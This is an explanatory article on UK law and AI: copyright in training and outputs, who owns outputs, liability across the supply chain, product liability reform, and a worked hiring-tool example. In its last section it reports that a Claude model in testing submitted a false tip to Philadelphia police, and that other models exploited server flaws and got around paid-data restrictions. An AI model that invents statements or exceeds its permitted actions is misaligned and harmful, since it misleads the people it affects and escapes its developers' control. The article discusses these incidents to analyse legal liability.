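The two courts disagree less than their results suggest, because they had different evidence. It is easier to show that a chatbot has memorised a song when it can reproduce the lyrics. But the courts also described models differently. Mrs Justice Smith treated weights as the product of patterns, while the Munich court was willing to find a copy in them if the text could be extracted.

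The German ruling does not bind UK courts, and OpenAI said it intended to appeal, according to Mills & Reeve. GEMA has also sued Suno, whose model generates songs, in the same court. Even if British judges adopted the Munich approach, it would mainly help the owners of famous works that appear widely online. A model is much less likely to have memorised the work of an obscure illustrator, who would therefore still need a ruling on the training itself.

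### Who is responsible for an infringing output?

When a user asks a chatbot for a song lyric and gets it word for word, it is not obvious who made the copy. The user typed the prompt, but the developer chose the training data and built the model. Developers often try to settle this in their terms of service. Under Stability's terms, DreamStudio users were "solely responsible" for what they generated. Such terms apply between the developer and the user, so a rights holder who has not agreed to them can still sue the developer.

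In Munich, OpenAI argued that its users were responsible for the outputs because they wrote the prompts. The court held OpenAI responsible because simple prompts had been enough to produce the lyrics.

UK courts have not decided this point for copyright, because Getty dropped its claim over outputs. The trade mark part of the judgment gives some indication of how they might approach it. Stability was liable for watermarks that appeared in response to users' prompts, despite its terms, but not for the release of the version 1 models that academic researchers had published on their own web pages. Trade mark law has different tests, so a court could reach another answer on copyright.

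The EU's highest court is considering a similar question in a case about Google's Gemini chatbot. In November 2026 one of the court's advisers suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* took this as a signal that developers should prevent their systems from reproducing news articles. The judges do not have to follow the adviser's opinion. Their rulings no longer bind UK courts, but British judges can take them into account, as Mrs Justice Smith did in the Getty case when she cited a 2022 EU ruling about copies in cloud storage.

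A claim over outputs avoids some of the difficulties of a claim over training, because the rights holder can show the court the offending text or picture and does not need to find out where the developer trained the model. But the remedy may be modest. Stability dealt with Getty's complaint by blocking particular prompts, which did not pay photographers for the use of their work in training.

### Who owns an output?

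The committee's copyright recommendation covered the use of works to train and run AI models, but not who owns what the models produce. Under a UK law dating from 1988, when a computer generates a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work with no human author, the person who made "the arrangements necessary" for its creation is treated as the author. The copyright lasts for 50 years after the work was made, whereas copyright in a book or picture by a human author normally lasts for 70 years after the author's death.

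This rule is hard to apply to generative AI because the person who made the arrangements could be the user who wrote the prompt or the company that built the model. Stability's licence said that the company claimed no rights in users' outputs, which removes one possible rival claim but does not establish that users have any copyright to enforce against others. Originality is also a problem, because copyright normally protects a work only if it is the author's own intellectual creation, and it is hard to see how a work with no human author could meet that standard.

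In its March 2026 report, the government proposed removing the special protection for computer-generated works. People who use AI as a tool could still have ordinary copyright if they contributed enough creativity. But a company that published a picture generated with no creative human input could no longer rely on the 1988 rule to stop a competitor from copying it. That might give publishers and advertisers a reason to keep commissioning human illustrators, although many would probably accept weaker protection for a much cheaper picture.

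## Who should answer when AI causes harm?

By the time an AI product harms someone, several companies have usually handled it. In its interim report, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee quoted four sets of witnesses on who should be responsible. None of them wanted one company to bear all the responsibility, but they had different ideas of what sharing it would mean.

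The Cambridge researchers Cobbe and Singh blamed the uncertainty over liability on long, international supply chains. The Trades Union Congress, which represents British trade unions, worried about discrimination. A hiring tool may be biased because of how a developer built it, what the employer asked for when buying it, or how managers applied it, and a worker can't tell which.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, wanted developers, providers (including intermediaries) and end users all to have obligations. DeepMind, now part of Google, wanted to divide responsibility according to what was most likely to lead to harm and who could comply in practice. This approach might leave some companies with very few duties.

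DeepMind's two tests can also give opposite answers. A hiring tool causes harm when an employer uses it to reject people, which suggests the employer should answer for it. But a small employer can't examine the model, which suggests the developer should. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, a group of MPs and peers, used similar reasoning against large developers in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It said that those best able to prevent harm should be responsible for doing so, and that powerful technology companies had "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers.

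These witnesses were mostly discussing duties to prevent harm. It is harder to agree on who should pay when prevention fails.

### Can existing law cope?

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks English law can already deal with most cases. The taskforce is an industry-led panel of lawyers and academics, backed by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. In July 2026 it published a 130-page legal statement on AI harms. Lavy, Munden and colleagues explain in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* that the statement doesn't bind the courts and covers only non-deliberate harm.

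The case for this approach is that judges have always extended the law of negligence to new technologies by comparing them with old ones. They can look closely at the facts and, unlike the drafters of a statute, don't have to guess what AI will be like in ten years. AI is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, but there is nearly always a person or company that decided to use it. Businesses can also agree by contract who will bear which losses.

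A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains how the taskforce would apply negligence law along the AI supply chain. A radiologist owes her patient a duty of care whether or not she uses AI to read the scan. The company that built the scan-reading tool may owe one too, if it should have known that the tool made harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model probably doesn't, because the model has so many uses that the developer may not have foreseen this one. A professional can be negligent for using an unsuitable tool or failing to check its output, and sometimes for not using AI when a competent colleague would have.

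The taskforce also answered the committee's original question of whether developers are liable when third parties use their models to do harm. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, it thought this unlikely unless the AI was "obviously dangerous" or the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. It compared developers of general-purpose AI to knife manufacturers, who know that some customers will commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do much more widespread damage. Unlike a knife manufacturer, a developer that runs a model on its own servers can also often see what its customers are doing and cut them off.

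The main weakness of leaving this to the courts is that nobody knows the answer until someone has been harmed and has paid for a lawsuit. The Law Gazette reported that the taskforce found no sign that a court had yet applied negligence to an AI failure. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, said the team had deliberately avoided saying what the law should be. So the statement is good evidence that judges could decide these cases, but not that victims would get enough compensation.

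### Has the committee's guidance appeared?

The committee wanted the government and regulators to explain where liability falls under existing law, and to legislate where appropriate. Most organisations that use AI are not technology companies, and ten pages of guidance from its own regulator would help a school or a small employer more than the taskforce's 130 pages. Parliament could then legislate to fill the gaps that the guidance exposed. Parliament is also better placed than a judge deciding a single case to choose who should bear a loss that nobody could reasonably have avoided, because that choice is partly political. Respondents to the government's AI white paper consultation were split, and many wanted ministers to step in.

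The government does not appear to have published such guidance by early December 2026. The taskforce's statement comes closest, but neither ministers nor regulators wrote it, and it excludes the deliberate harm that the committee's wording seems mainly to describe. Some professional bodies have produced their own guidance. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) mentions guidance from the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors, which courts would probably consult when deciding whether a surveyor had used AI carelessly.

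Legislation has been discussed more than acted on. The Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for an AI Bill and a new regulator in September 2026. In the October Budget, the government promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) describes this as the first formal pledge of its kind by a British government. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends reforms, said in a July 2025 discussion paper on AI that it might one day run a project on civil or criminal liability for the acts of AI (Law Commission, 2025). It did not start one, but its work on product liability has gone much further.

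### Liability without proof of fault

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies only to products that go on the market after that date, according to Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*. An injured person has to prove a defect and the damage it caused but does not have to prove carelessness, which is also the rule under the UK's Consumer Protection Act.

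The argument for this is that the producer, unlike the victim, has the code, the training data and the test results. The producer can also fix the product, insure against claims and spread the cost across all its customers. APIL, an association of injury lawyers, has warned that claimants will struggle to show a defect in software they can't inspect, particularly before a case has begun. Under the directive, a court can presume a defect if the producer fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

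The UK may follow. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 generally covers AI only when it forms part of a physical product, and in October 2026 the Law Commission opened a consultation on changing that. The Law Commission's *Product liability* page lists its provisional proposals, which include:

- counting software and AI as products, however the customer receives them;
- presuming a defect, unless the producer can disprove it, where the evidence is exceptionally difficult;
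- making online marketplaces potentially liable;
- compensating people for lost or corrupted data, with a new framework for psychiatric harm.

The consultation closes on 14 January 2027 and the Law Commission expects to report late that year, so a new Act is unlikely before 2028.

Even if claimants didn't have to prove fault, they would still have to prove a defect, and it's not clear what counts as a defect in AI. A kettle that explodes is clearly defective, but a tool that reads scans better than any doctor will still miss some tumours, and one miss may not make it defective. Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University argues that the usual tests are for static conditions in a product, while AI products exhibit "behavior", according to Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026). If courts treated every error as a defect, producers would in effect be insuring all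 their users. If courts instead compared the tool with a competent doctor, victims would again have to argue something close to negligence.

### What Parliament did for self-driving cars

Parliament has already avoided much of this argument for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim, who doesn't have to prove that anyone was negligent. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which became law eight days before the committee published its final report, requires a company to answer for how each authorised vehicle drives. It also protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the vehicle is driving itself.

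The insurer's later claim may still face the old difficulty about software, which is why Bevan (2019), in *Law Commission Consultation on Automated Vehicles*, thought product liability law needed a review. But the victim doesn't have to wait for the companies to settle that claim.

This is probably the best British model for the statutes the committee had in mind, but it would be hard to copy. Drivers already had to have insurance, and a car crash is easy to notice. No law requires an employer to insure against a bad hiring tool, and an applicant it rejects may never find out that the tool exists.

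### A recruitment tool that rejects the wrong people

Suppose a UK vendor uses a US developer's general-purpose model to build a tool that scores CVs. A British employer buys the tool and rejects everyone with a low score. The tool marks people down for employment gaps, so the employer rejects many well-qualified women who took time off to raise children.

A rejected woman's best claim is against the employer, for indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. She has to show that the scoring puts women at a particular disadvantage and that it put her at that disadvantage. The employer then has to show that using the tool was a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. She doesn't need to prove that anyone was careless or meant to discriminate. If she wins, her compensation for lost earnings will reflect her chance of getting the job, which may have been small if there were 200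 applicants. If the discrimination was unintentional, the tribunal must consider other remedies before it awards any money.

Now suppose the tool rejects people because it can't read CVs laid out in two columns. That is just as unfair, but the Equality Act doesn't cover it, because the rejection has nothing to do with sex, race or any other protected characteristic. English law also gives nobody a general right to fair consideration for a job. Data protection law may let applicants challenge a fully automated rejection and ask for a human to review it, which could help if the vacancy is still open.

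Suing the vendor for negligence would be difficult. The applicants have lost money rather than suffered an injury, and courts rarely make a company pay for purely financial loss to people it never dealt with. In Kapfunde v Abbey National (1998), the Court of Appeal held that a doctor who assessed a job applicant's health for a bank owed her no duty of care, and a vendor that scores CVs for an employer looks fairly similar. The vendor could be liable under the Equality Act for knowingly helping the employer to discriminate, but not if it had no idea the tool was biased. The US developer has even less connection to the applicants, and a claim against it would probably fail.

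Contracts then determine how much of the loss each business bears. Say the employer pays £200,000 to settle the applicants' claims. The vendor breached its contract, but its terms limit its liability to a year's fees, £30,000. Under the developer's terms, the vendor can recover only £1,000. The employer therefore bears £170,000, the vendor £29,000 and the developer £1,000, whatever each of them contributed to the bias. Courts can strike down unreasonable terms in some business contracts, but they are reluctant to release companies from deals they chose to make.

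The vendor could easily do worse if a large employer insisted on unlimited compensation while the developer refused to change its standard terms. A&O Shearman calls companies in this position the "squeezed middle".

### If somebody is physically hurt

Suppose instead that the vendor's tool assigns new recruits to jobs. It overlooks a recruit's balance disorder and assigns him to work on a roof, where he falls and breaks his back. He is in a much stronger legal position than the rejected applicants.

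An employer has a duty to provide a safe system of work, and keeps that duty even if it hands the task to someone else. In its final statement, the taskforce concluded that an employer would probably be liable if AI caused the kind of harm it had to protect workers from, even if using the AI was not negligent. British employers generally have to carry insurance for injuries to staff, so there should be money to compensate an injured worker. The worker could also sue the vendor for negligence, since courts are much readier to recognise a duty to avoid physical injury, and a company's terms can't exclude liability for negligently injuring people.

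The same reasoning could help a patient whose hospital buys a diagnostic tool that misses a tumour. The taskforce thought an NHS trust could be liable for a fault in such a tool even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps. The trust could seek a contribution from the developer, but only if the developer was also liable to the patient. If the developer had been careful too, the trust would bear the whole loss.

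The recruit can't currently use the Consumer Protection Act against the vendor, because the tool is only software. He probably could if the same model had been steering a forklift truck that ran him over. That distinction is hard to defend, and the Law Commission's proposals would remove it.

Neither those proposals nor the EU directive would do much for the rejected applicants, because product liability doesn't cover purely financial loss. Courts are sensibly cautious about such claims, because one bad credit-scoring model could cost millions of people money, and a company can't insure against claims of unknown size from people it can't identify. But AI that makes decisions about jobs, loans and benefits will mostly do financial harm, so an approach built around physical injury will miss a lot of it. The main exception is financial loss from relying on a false statement. A business whose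 chatbot answers customers on its behalf may have to compensate a customer who loses money by believing it.

### Proving what happened inside the model

A claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's mistake. With AI, even the developer may not know why a model produced a particular answer. The taskforce suggested running the tool again with different inputs, such as the same CV without the career break. That could work well if the vendor has kept the version in use at the time. If it hasn't, a court may draw conclusions in the claimant's favour.

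Courts have sometimes relaxed the normal test. In Fairchild v Glenhaven (2002), workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers exposed them to it. Nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease, so the House of Lords held that it was enough that an employer had materially increased the risk. Judges have not applied this rule outside personal injury. The taskforce also pointed to a related rule for cases where several parties each contribute to one harm, which might suit a long supply chain.

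Lavy said the gap was more theoretical than real. That may be true for a hospital patient with a large claim and good lawyers, but it's less convincing for a job applicant whose claim is worth a few thousand pounds, because expert evidence about the model could cost more than she would win.

Opaque decisions are easier to challenge under the Equality Act than in negligence. In Essop v Home Office (2017), ethnic minority and older civil servants had passed a promotion test at lower rates, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't have to explain the difference. A job applicant assessed by an AI tool could use the same argument if she could get the pass rates from the employer. This suggests that changing what victims must prove, and giving them access to the evidence, would help more than another general statement that somebody is liable.

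### Harm that nobody intended

The committee's phrase about using AI "to inflict harm" fits its 2023 view that "humans instruct a model or tool and use the outputs". A fraudster who clones somebody's voice uses AI this way. But the description fits AI agents poorly, because they take a general instruction and choose the steps themselves.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In one test on 18 July, the company asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model reached a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders and filled in its tip form. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Police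 found the tip marked as spam, and it had not reached investigators.

Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). In other cases, models exploited software flaws on outside servers and got around restrictions on paid data.

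Read literally, the committee's recommendation doesn't apply, because nobody at Anthropic used AI to inflict harm on the police. But Anthropic is clearly the one that should answer, because it built the model, wrote the instructions and ran the test, with no long supply chain involved.

English negligence law would handle this better than the committee's wording. The taskforce thought developers and deployers were very likely to be liable for what AI does autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Filling in a form on a live website was probably foreseeable, because it is one of the most ordinary things to do there and Anthropic's list of forbidden actions suggests it knew the model might do something unwanted on such a site. The taskforce was less sure about highly autonomous agents, and accepted that courts might have to develop the law to hold the companies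 behind them liable.

Even so, an English police force in the same position would probably recover nothing, because it would have lost only a little staff time. If officers had acted on the tip and arrested an innocent man, he would have a more serious complaint but would still have to show that Anthropic owed him a duty of care.

Criminal law has a bigger gap. A person in England who knowingly sends the police a false report can be guilty of wasting police time, but here no human knew about the tip until much later. The Law Commission's 2025 paper discussed a similar case, in which a company's AI makes false statements and "no humans checked the outputs before they were sent", according to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*. The company could then be better off legally if it didn't check, unless the law also punished it for failing to supervise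 the AI.
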